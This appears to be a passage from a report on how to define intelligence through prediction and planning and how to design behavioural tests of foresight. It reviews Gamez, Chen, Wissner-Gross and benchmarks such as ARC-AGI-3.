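An agent that knows what sets off the sprinklers can predict what will happen after an electrician disconnects the alarm. Some researchers think that intelligence consists mostly of accurate prediction. A definition based on prediction seems to avoid Chen's complaint about adaptation, because it refers to the future.

Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens of Lund University argued in 2022 that accurate prediction is a good approximation to intelligence. An animal whose senses and muscles work more slowly than its surroundings change can't survive by reacting alone, so it has to predict. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) treat prediction as the means by which living things adapt, so they see prediction and adaptation as compatible. They divide accuracy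 into trueness and precision. A forecast of rain at some point this month is probably true but not precise. Narrowing it to ten past four this afternoon makes it precise, but probably wrong.

Poth and colleagues use the word "prediction" very broadly. A tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and then lets go, often landing on the animal. They count this as a prediction. In this report's terms, it is anticipation from a cue, because the tick doesn't compare dropping with staying.

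### How to score a prediction

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the computer scientist Gamez (2021) developed a numerical measure of predictive ability. A dog in a room detects smells that a person can't, and a simple robot may detect only how far away things are. Testing all three on the same description of the room would be unfair, so Gamez scores each agent on how well it predicts its own internal states, such as its sensor readings.

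The predictions are probabilities. To compare the predicted probabilities, p, with the actual ones, q, Gamez uses a measure called the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

H is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and a prediction scores 1 − H. If the actual chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 1 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.85. A forecast of 100% scores only 0.60 because it is overconfident, even though rain is likely.

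Gamez adds up these scores over all the situations the agent can tell apart and adjusts the total for complexity so that easy predictions count for less. Predicting well in two nearly identical environments gives about the same total as predicting well in one. How fast the total rises is a separate score, much like Wang's rate of improvement.

In an early trial, a simulated agent explored a maze and predicted what its sensors would detect after each turn or jump. The maze contained rewards, but collecting them didn't affect the score. *P* (Gamez, 2025) adds an experiment on predicting data that change over time.

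An agent could inflate its score by keeping many counters that go up by 1 at every step and predicting their values perfectly. Gamez acknowledges this and suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the environment. For anyone interested in foresight, a bigger problem is that an agent could get a high score without looking ahead, because Gamez also counts predictions about past events, such as the Big Bang, and the labels that a face-recognition program gives to pictures.

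### Do intelligence tests measure prediction?

In a passage that Chen quotes, Gamez connects prediction with intelligence through Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes and so, in Gamez's view, predict the next item. *Choosing Complexity* (2026) notes that scores on such puzzles correlate strongly with general intelligence, the factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Poth and colleagues similarly think that the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test for adults, measures the ability to abstract and think forward.

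But the missing shape doesn't depend on anything that happens later. People find it by working out a rule. Those who do this well may also be good at foreseeing a drought, but the correlation doesn't show that, because the test doesn't require them to foresee anything. For machines, the puzzles are even weaker evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues use them to measure how well an AI system finds abstract rules, but don't treat them as a strong indicator of its overall intelligence. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel (2012) accepts that smarter people tend to predict better, but questions mathematical theories that extend the link far beyond human and animal life.

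### The forecaster and the umbrella

A weather-forecasting system predicts accurately but pursues no goals, and Chen says most people wouldn't call it intelligent. Gamez already accepts that machine-learning systems can outscore people within the systems' specialities, and so could reply that the forecasting system is intelligent about the weather and nothing else. This reply is consistent, but it is quite far from the everyday idea of intelligence. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* departs from that idea just as much.

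That 2013 paper defines intelligence as the ability to predict sequences of symbols, which an agent can do without affecting the world.

In Chen's other case, two people foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is just prediction, they are equally intelligent, even though one of them gets wet. Gamez defends ignoring results with the example of a strong agent and a weak one that both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres. Only the strong one can move it and get the reward, but that doesn't make it more intelligent.

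This is a good reason to leave out physical strength, but it doesn't apply to the umbrella, which the second person could easily have picked up. E.V.R., the accountant with frontal lobe damage, similarly had trouble using what he could predict. Most people would probably count using predictions to make decisions as part of intelligence, but not lifting rocks.

### Prediction plus benefit

Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". It has three parts:

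- Spontaneous prediction is simulating actions and their consequences without an outside event to set it off. It uses knowledge and reasoning, and the agent revises its probabilities as new information arrives. Planning for the future belongs here.
- Reactive prediction starts with a stimulus and ends when the event is over, as when somebody sees a truck coming and jumps aside. It relies on recognising patterns and leaves no time for feedback.
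- Gainability is the ability to think of possible actions and judge the value of their results. Suppose two people both expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses early and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions are the same, but the second person thought of a better way to use them.

Spontaneous prediction and gainability together are very close to planning, and Chen also says that systems without spontaneous prediction are not intelligent. The hypothesis therefore gives planning a role in intelligence that Chen thinks is missing when intelligence is defined as adaptation. But like any definition that requires planning, it excludes capable agents that only react.

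The line between the two kinds of prediction isn't clear. Chen describes a student who allows 30 minutes to walk to school, realises after 20 that they are only halfway, and starts to run. Checking the time triggered the new prediction, which suggests that it was reactive. But the student also revised an estimate using new information, which is supposed to be a feature of spontaneous prediction. A chess player thinking about how to answer a move is a similar case. Chen's distinction combines what triggers a prediction with how much thought goes into it, and these don't always go together.

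### Did the benefit come from the prediction?

To compare people with machines, Chen suggests a simulated world in which the subject does the laundry. The testers control the weather and the accuracy of the forecast. They test prediction by asking the subject when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, and gainability by measuring how wet the clothes end up.

A robot could do well on both without its predictions affecting what it does. Suppose it answers the questions correctly but always hangs the clothes out at nine and brings them in at noon. If it happens to rain only in the afternoons, the clothes stay dry because of the timetable.

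Chen observes that we often praise people's intelligence by saying that things would have ended badly if they hadn't acted as they did. But a squirrel that hadn't stored any cones would have starved, whether or not it predicted the winter. We need to know whether the agent would have acted differently if it had expected something different. The testers could check this by changing the forecast but not the weather, although a robot with a fixed rule to bring the clothes in whenever the forecast mentions rain would still pass.

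Luck also affects the results of good decisions. Suppose a person loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 5 for getting soaked, and the chance of rain is 30% every day. Over ten typical days, someone who always carries an umbrella loses 10 points and someone who never does loses 15. Always carrying it is the better policy, but it gives the worse result on seven of the ten days. Chen requires an actual benefit, so an evaluator who watched for one day would usually prefer the person with the worse policy.

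A possible solution is to score decisions as well as results. *Game Intelligence* (2023) does this for games such as chess by comparing a player's moves with those of a strong machine, so a player who blunders and wins anyway loses some credit. The comparison works only if the machine is better than the player, and no such machine exists for most decisions in life.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

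For Chen, benefit depends on the agent's own beliefs and desires. Someone who likes getting wet did well to leave the umbrella at home, and someone who works hard to give their family a better life can be acting intelligently without gaining anything personally. This seems reasonable, but an observer then has to know what the agent wants. Otherwise, the observer can excuse almost any bad result by supposing that the agent wanted it.

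Chen also lets intelligence depend on the observer's opinion. An animal licking its wound behaves intelligently according to an observer who thinks this helps it heal, but not according to one who thinks it causes infection. But whether licking helps is a question of fact, unlike whether rain is pleasant. If observers' opinions counted, the same animal would get different scores from different people, which is awkward for a definition intended to make comparisons fair.

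Testers can avoid both problems by setting a goal themselves, such as keeping the clothes dry. But then they don't learn whether the agent can judge for itself what is worth having, which is half of gainability.

### Does current AI only react?

Chen claims that current AI systems can't count as intelligent because they mainly make reactive predictions and lack gainability. This was already doubtful when the paper appeared in January 2026. A reactive prediction is supposed to be a single quick response, but the Sokoban network does better with extra computing time, and language models can plan in writing.

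Somebody usually has to give a language model a task, but an exam question also prompts a student's thinking. Chen's laundry test starts with a question too. If any outside prompt makes a prediction reactive, neither people nor machines could show spontaneous prediction in their answers. Gainability is harder to assess because it isn't clear whether a language model values anything. Chen allows the benefit to go to somebody else if the agent values that outcome, so the answer depends partly on whether valuing an outcome requires more than reliably choosing actions that lead to it.

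### Solving and planning as separate abilities

*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) divides intelligence into solving and planning, and represents them separately in the mathematics. Solving means reducing uncertainty about the current step. Planning means splitting a complex goal into a sequence of smaller ones and considering alternative ways through them. This is narrower than the definition used here, under which a walker who compares taking an umbrella with leaving it at home is planning, even if they don't split the goal into parts.

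Someone building a shed is solving a problem when they make a joint fit, and planning when they make sure the foundations are ready before the walls go up. Solving can be enough by itself, as with Kirsh's jigsaw puzzles, but planning isn't enough without solving, because a good schedule doesn't make the joints fit. Hochberg thinks planning makes agents more accurate and efficient, especially when goals are complex.

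This counts planning toward intelligence without requiring it, which is an advantage over Chen's hypothesis. But the two abilities are hard to measure separately. If two people build equally good sheds, one may have planned the work carefully, while the other was so good at fixing mistakes that the order of the steps hardly mattered. Hochberg acknowledges that the framework isn't yet easy to test.

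### Keeping options open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, do without explicit goals. They suggest that adaptive behaviour may come from keeping as many different futures as possible within reach, and express this as a force:

F = T × ∇S(x, τ)

Here x is the system's present state and τ (tau) is the horizon. S measures the diversity of the paths the system could take from x within that time. If all the paths are equally likely, S is proportional to the logarithm of their number, so a state with eight possible paths has three times the S of a state with two. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The force pushes the system in that direction, and T scales the force's strength.

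In simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. A disc too big to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc inside. In another simulation, two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach. Such behaviour appeared only when the horizon, τ, was long enough. For the cart, τ had to be longer than the time the pole needed to swing through half a circle.

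Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* quotes Wissner-Gross as saying the software "self-determines what its own objective is". But Ball (2013) points out that the researchers simply imposed this force, and nothing about the particles explains why they should follow it. So the objective of keeping options open came from the researchers. The discs don't predict anything either, since the simulation program calculates the possible futures and which way to push. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that behaving like this could help living things survive, but the simulations don't show that any animal behaves this way.

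### What predictive definitions add to adaptation

Predictive definitions let evaluators give credit before the benefits arrive. In October, when the barn is still full, an evaluator who knows the local climate can assess a farmer's forecast for February. Chen's requirement that the benefit come from the prediction would also, at least in principle, distinguish the farmer from the squirrel.

But these definitions don't measure how far ahead an agent looks. Apart from the adjustment for complexity, Gamez gives a prediction about the next second the same weight as one about next winter, so an agent can make up for knowing nothing about winter with many good short-term predictions. Wissner-Gross and Freer include a time horizon, but they choose its length themselves.

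The proposed tests also don't show whether an agent compared its options. As with the planner and the hoarder in the food-storing year, two farmers can get the same score if one stores hay after working out whether to sell half the herd and the other stores the same amount because their family always has. Asking for their forecasts doesn't distinguish them if both expect the same winter.

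## What should a behavioural test of forward-looking intelligence measure?

The two farmers who store the same amount of hay would probably act differently if a neighbour offered them free winter grazing. The farmer who had worked out what the herd needed would store less, and the one following family custom would fill the barn as usual. So we can test for foresight by changing what is coming and checking whether the agent's choice changes too. The test needs careful design, because otherwise an agent can pass without looking ahead, or look ahead and still fail.

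### Building the test

Suppose testers want to know whether the warden of a mountain hut thinks ahead. On Friday the warden has a fixed budget to spend on supplies for the winter.

The test must score results that arrive well after the choice. Otherwise a myopic agent can get a perfect score, and a planner who gives something up now loses points for it. If the testers visit the hut on Saturday and score how well the guests eat, a warden who spent everything on steak and wine will get top marks. The testers must instead score the results in January, when the hut needs fuel.

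The warden also needs advance evidence of what is coming, because otherwise the test would measure luck. If a rockfall that nobody could have foreseen crushes the fuel tank, a warden with spare gas was lucky, and one without it made no mistake. The agent also has to be able to detect and understand the evidence, so a written weather forecast would be fair to most wardens but not to a squirrel.

If a van comes up every morning, the warden can wait until the tank is empty and order more fuel that day. The hut will be as warm in January as one whose warden planned in October, even though the first warden only corrected a problem after it appeared. So the test must prevent late corrections, or at least penalise them. In this example, snow prevents them by closing the road after Friday's delivery.

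To rule out habit, and instinct in animals, the problem has to be new to the agent. A warden in their twentieth winter may just repeat last year's order. But if everything about the problem were new, nobody could make sense of it. The warden should already know how snow affects the roads and how much guests eat, but might never have ordered for a film crew that is staying all January and bringing its own generator.

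A warden who always orders as much as the van can carry could still do well on the test so far without having thought about January. The testers therefore need a second case that differs only in the forecast or the goal, and in which a different order is best. For example, the film crew might cancel, or the owner might decide that leaving no food for the mice in spring matters most. If the warden's order stays the same, the good result in the first case is no evidence of foresight.

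Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a notation that makes this last requirement exact. An agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action a, given h, everything the agent has observed and done so far, and g, its task:

π(a | h, g)

The testers compare the agent's choice after history h with its choice after h′, which differs only in the forecast, or they keep h and change the task to g′. Some changes should affect where an action leads, and others only how much the result is worth, because an agent with a successor representation can adjust immediately to the second kind but not to the first.

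### A year without a winter

In the food-storing year, where three harsh periods follow seven mild ones, the planner and the inborn hoarder both earn 24 points and the feeder earns 21. Now suppose all ten periods are mild. Just before period 5, a hot spring appears in the agents' territory. None of them has seen this happen before, but they have all visited other hot springs in winter and found plenty of food there. An agent that can put these facts together has good reason to think it won't need a store.

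The planner feeds in all ten periods and earns 30 points. But the days shorten as usual, so the hoarder still stores food in periods 5 to 7, and it never needs that food. It earns 1 point in each of those periods and 3 in each of the other seven, for a total of 24. The two agents scored the same in an ordinary year, but now they are 6 points apart.

The feeder also earns 30, though, because always feeding is the best policy when there is no winter, so the testers need the ordinary year as well. A "startled hoarder", which abandons its routine whenever anything strange happens, would look like a planner because it would stop storing when the hot spring appeared. The testers therefore add a third year, in which something equally strange but irrelevant happens before period 5, such as a balloon landing in the forest, and winter comes as usual.

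| Agent | Ordinary year | Hot spring, no winter | Balloon, usual winter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 24 | 30 | 24 | 78 |
| Startled hoarder | 24 | 30 | 21 | 75 |
| Feeder | 21 | 30 | 21 | 72 |
| Hoarder | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Coin-tosser (average) | 22.1 | 20 | 22.1 | 64.2 |

Only the planner gets the best possible score in every year. The total scores are fairly close, so the choices are more informative. The right pattern is to store three times in the first year, not at all in the second and three times in the third. An agent that tosses a coin in every mild period has a 27% chance of getting the ordinary year right, but only about one chance in 14,000 of getting all three years right.

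Real signs are less reliable. Suppose a hot spring prevents winter only four times out of five. Storing is then worth 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 points on average, against 3 for feeding, so the planner still feeds throughout. It earns 30 in a year without winter and 21 in a year with one, while the hoarder earns 24 either way. The planner's policy is better, with an average of 28.2, but a tester who looked at the result of a single year would have a one in five chance of preferring the hoarder. Scoring the choice against the evidence available at the time avoids this, because the planner then gets full marks whether or not winter comes.

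An agent may also fail to store food because it is impatient rather than because it lacks foresight. Testers can test for impatience separately by offering a choice between a small amount of food now and a larger amount later, with both options in plain view.

The test could also measure an agent's horizon directly, rather than only giving a pass or fail. Testers would lengthen the delay between the choice and its result, keep the rest of the problem the same, and find the longest delay at which a changed forecast still changes what the agent does.

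### Many first trials

A problem can be new to an agent only once, so the agent gets very few attempts at it. A single first trial makes habit an unlikely explanation for success, but it does little to rule out luck. This matters because Coelho Mollo's account of intelligent behaviour excludes agents that show the right features once or a few times when luck or coincidence is a better explanation.

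The test should use many different new problems. If an agent faced a hot spring every year for a hundred years, the problem would be new only the first time, and the agent could follow a habit in the other 99 years. Ten problems with different signs, materials and delays would test it on a new problem ten times. Suppose each problem is a pair of cases with two options in each, and the agent passes only by choosing correctly in both. An agent that always picks the same option passes none, because the right option changes within each pair. An agent that guesses passes one pair in four on average and has about a 2% chance of passing six or more out of ten.

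Variety also fits Coelho Mollo's emphasis on generality, but it is hard to achieve with animals. Somebody could invent ten new problems for a person in an afternoon, whereas crows need a lot of training before they understand even one apparatus. Testing thirty birds on one problem each would be easier, but we would learn about the group and very little about any particular bird.

An agent might also learn during the test, after a few problems, that strange signs matter, so testers should hold back the results until the end, much as Lind recommends testing animals without rewards. For AI systems, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping test questions private, because a system that saw the solutions in training may repeat them. It also recommends varying the format, since the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores.

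A test built on novelty could miss some capable agents. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describe two kinds that Wang's definition may also leave out. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light, and a record of its own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does something very impressive but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get fed or dressed.

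The composer would probably run out of fuel at the hut, but may plan a symphony with great care, preparing in the first movement for a theme that returns in the last. Testers should therefore choose problems from fields that the agent knows and cares about. If the bee has no need to compare outcomes, a low score for foresight may be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the bee has no intelligence. Crosby and Shevlin want success at complex tasks to count for more, and a test of foresight can't replace a measure of that success.

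### What do existing measures credit?

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to this test among the measures already in use. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt by the number the player took, and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and an AI system needed 20, the system scores (10/20)² = 25%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking for longer doesn't lower the score.

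These games are varied and new to the player, who gets credit for a level only by finishing it. Planning helps, because a player who can predict where moves lead will need fewer of them. But the board changes only when the player acts, so there are no approaching events to prepare for. Some games also have an Undo button, which allows trial and error but uses extra actions. The score counts exploratory moves together with those that carry out a plan, so a player who explores for 5 moves and then takes 15 to finish scores the same as one who explores for 12 and finishes in 8.

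Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very quickly. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, although people had solved every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% on the adapted setup.

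The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two memory settings on.

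A model on the standard setup may be a bit like Shallice and Burgess's patients, who seemed to form intentions normally but failed to recall them later. It might make a plan and still lose track of it between moves. So it matters a great deal whether we test the model alone or the model with its memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, although they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. For a test of foresight, the whole system seems the right choice, since nobody would test a person's planning by wiping their memory after every step.

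Help from designers is a bigger worry. The foundation hired researchers to write control programs for AI models, using three of the public games as examples. One of these programs raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without the program. The researchers presumably supplied some of the foresight behind the first result, just as the programmers of Block's conversation machine supplied its intelligence. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private, partly for this reason.

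The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra plans comes from its notes. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the board and planning its moves. Finishing a game in few moves would be weaker evidence on its own, because a player might also do that by using good habits learned from similar games.

*A Definition of AGI* gives planning 1% of the total score and adaptation another 1%, so a system that cannot plan could score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 nothing for either ability, and gave GPT-5 full marks for planning and nothing for adaptation. One of their sample questions is to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are to and from London. Each travel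 day counts for both cities, so the solution is to start in Reykjavik, fly to London on day 7 and fly to Bucharest on day 10.

Finding this route means comparing several sequences, so planning does help in answering the question. But the question includes everything the traveller needs to know, and a bad first draft does no harm. The task is more like the choices K.C. made on paper than like running a hut.

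Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that Hendrycks and colleagues give their ten areas equal weight and test each system only once. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for storing new memories would still earn nine points for speed, even though Reynolds considers storing new memories essential to general intelligence. Anyone who thinks planning is essential could make the same objection more strongly, since planning is only a tenth of one area.

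Burnell and colleagues, including Shane Legg, also divide general intelligence into ten faculties, and name planning as part of one of them, executive functions. Legg's formula with Hutter, however, has no term for planning. Burnell and colleagues would report a separate result for each faculty, showing how many adults in a representative sample the system outperforms. The results would then show weak executive functions, but the average for that faculty could still hide a weakness in planning.

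The "time horizon" used by the research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, not how far ahead it plans. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model with an eight-hour horizon is estimated to have an even chance of completing tasks that take those people eight hours. Correcting the spelling in a long book could take someone days, though each correction depends on a single sentence. Choosing a chess move may take two minutes but require looking ten moves ahead. Longer tasks probably involve more planning on average. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with them, but say that researchers still need to demonstrate such links.

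The biologist Michael Levin's "cognitive light cone" is much closer to what a test of foresight should measure. It is the reach, in space and time, of the largest goals an agent can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it over the next few minutes, while a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after their death. It is hard to tell from behaviour how far the cone extends. A squirrel's stored food is useful four months later, but that doesn't show that the squirrel has a goal four months away. Testers could estimate how far ahead the cone extends by finding the longest delay at which a changed forecast still changes the agent's choice.

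In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose scoring AI agents on five separate qualities, one of which they link to planning. Their main method is to keep a task the same, make one controlled change and compare the agent's behaviour with and without it. To test planning, they would insert errors into the output of the agent's tools, such as a web search, and check whether the agent revises its plan to suit the error. They treat an agent that just repeats the failed step as model-free, and one that switches strategy as model-based.

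But an agent that changes course after an error is responding to feedback, which it could do with a short list of fixed responses, such as waiting if a website is down and trying another password if the first one fails. The method would test foresight better if the change came earlier and affected the agent's forecast. For example, while an agent is booking a trip, testers could tell it that the airport will close on the day of the return flight. Upreti and colleagues haven't yet run their test on any agent, but they suggest applying their changes to the ARC-AGI-3 games. To test foresight, the games would also need a board that changes on its own after a visible warning, no Undo button, and a twin version of each game in which the warning calls for a different move.

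### Should a definition name the process?

A behavioural test can only reveal facts about an agent's policy, and a big enough lookup table could have the same policy as a planner. The AI researcher Richard Ngo would rather define intelligence by processes such as planning and abstraction. Ngo thinks Legg was right to start from behaviour when many people were wary of discussing very capable AI, but thinks researchers can now do better. Even if both kinds of definition ranked every possible agent in the same order, Ngo would expect the one based on processes to be far more helpful for thinking about advanced AI.

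One reason to agree is that knowing an agent's process helps us predict what it will do in untested cases. If we know the warden compares outcomes, we can expect a sensible response to a flood or a fuel strike. Knowing only that the warden passed ten pairs of problems, we would have to assume that the new problem is similar enough to those.

Another objection is that defining intelligence as success makes it an advantage by definition, although people sometimes do better by being less clever. A trader who obviously couldn't work out how to cheat may win more trust, and better deals, than a sharper rival. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, this trader may count as more intelligent than the rival, which sounds wrong. The objection affects Legg and Hutter's definition more than the hut test, which scores whether a choice suits the evidence rather than how well the agent's life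 goes.

One can reply by appealing to Coelho Mollo's neutrality between species and mechanisms. He thinks it likely that differently organised minds can produce intelligence, and would give up this assumption only if research showed that one kind of organisation was necessary. On this approach, researchers first identify intelligent behaviour and then ask how each agent produces it. If they included planning in the definition of intelligence, they would assume part of the answer to the second question before investigating it.

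This is a good reply to definitions that mention brains or language. It is weaker against definitions based on planning, because a person can compare predicted outcomes in imagination, a chess program by search, and a language model in writing. Such a definition would therefore be neutral between species and materials, although it would still favour one way of choosing over others that might work as well.

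The practical case for testing behaviour is stronger. Researchers can examine and alter the inner activity of a Sokoban network, but they can't yet do the same with a crow, so a scale that required such access would be of little use for comparing the two. Many engineers also care mainly about results. Zhu's formal goal for a general-purpose agent is to maximise average reward across many environments and tasks, and the score doesn't depend on whether the agent uses a world model.

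A behavioural test can also miss intelligence. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, so they could fail a test that required them to act. Coelho Mollo accepts that we need other evidence in such cases, for instance that people normally behave intelligently when they can move.

Behavioural and internal evidence work well together. Upreti and colleagues call examining an agent's internal activity the most precise of their methods and the hardest to use widely, and would combine it with controlled changes and with observation of agents at work. Researchers can use a behavioural test to compare agents on a common scale, and can also look inside those whose internal activity is accessible. If they found a stored list of warnings and responses in an agent that had passed all ten pairs, they could test it with an eleventh warning that wasn't on the list.
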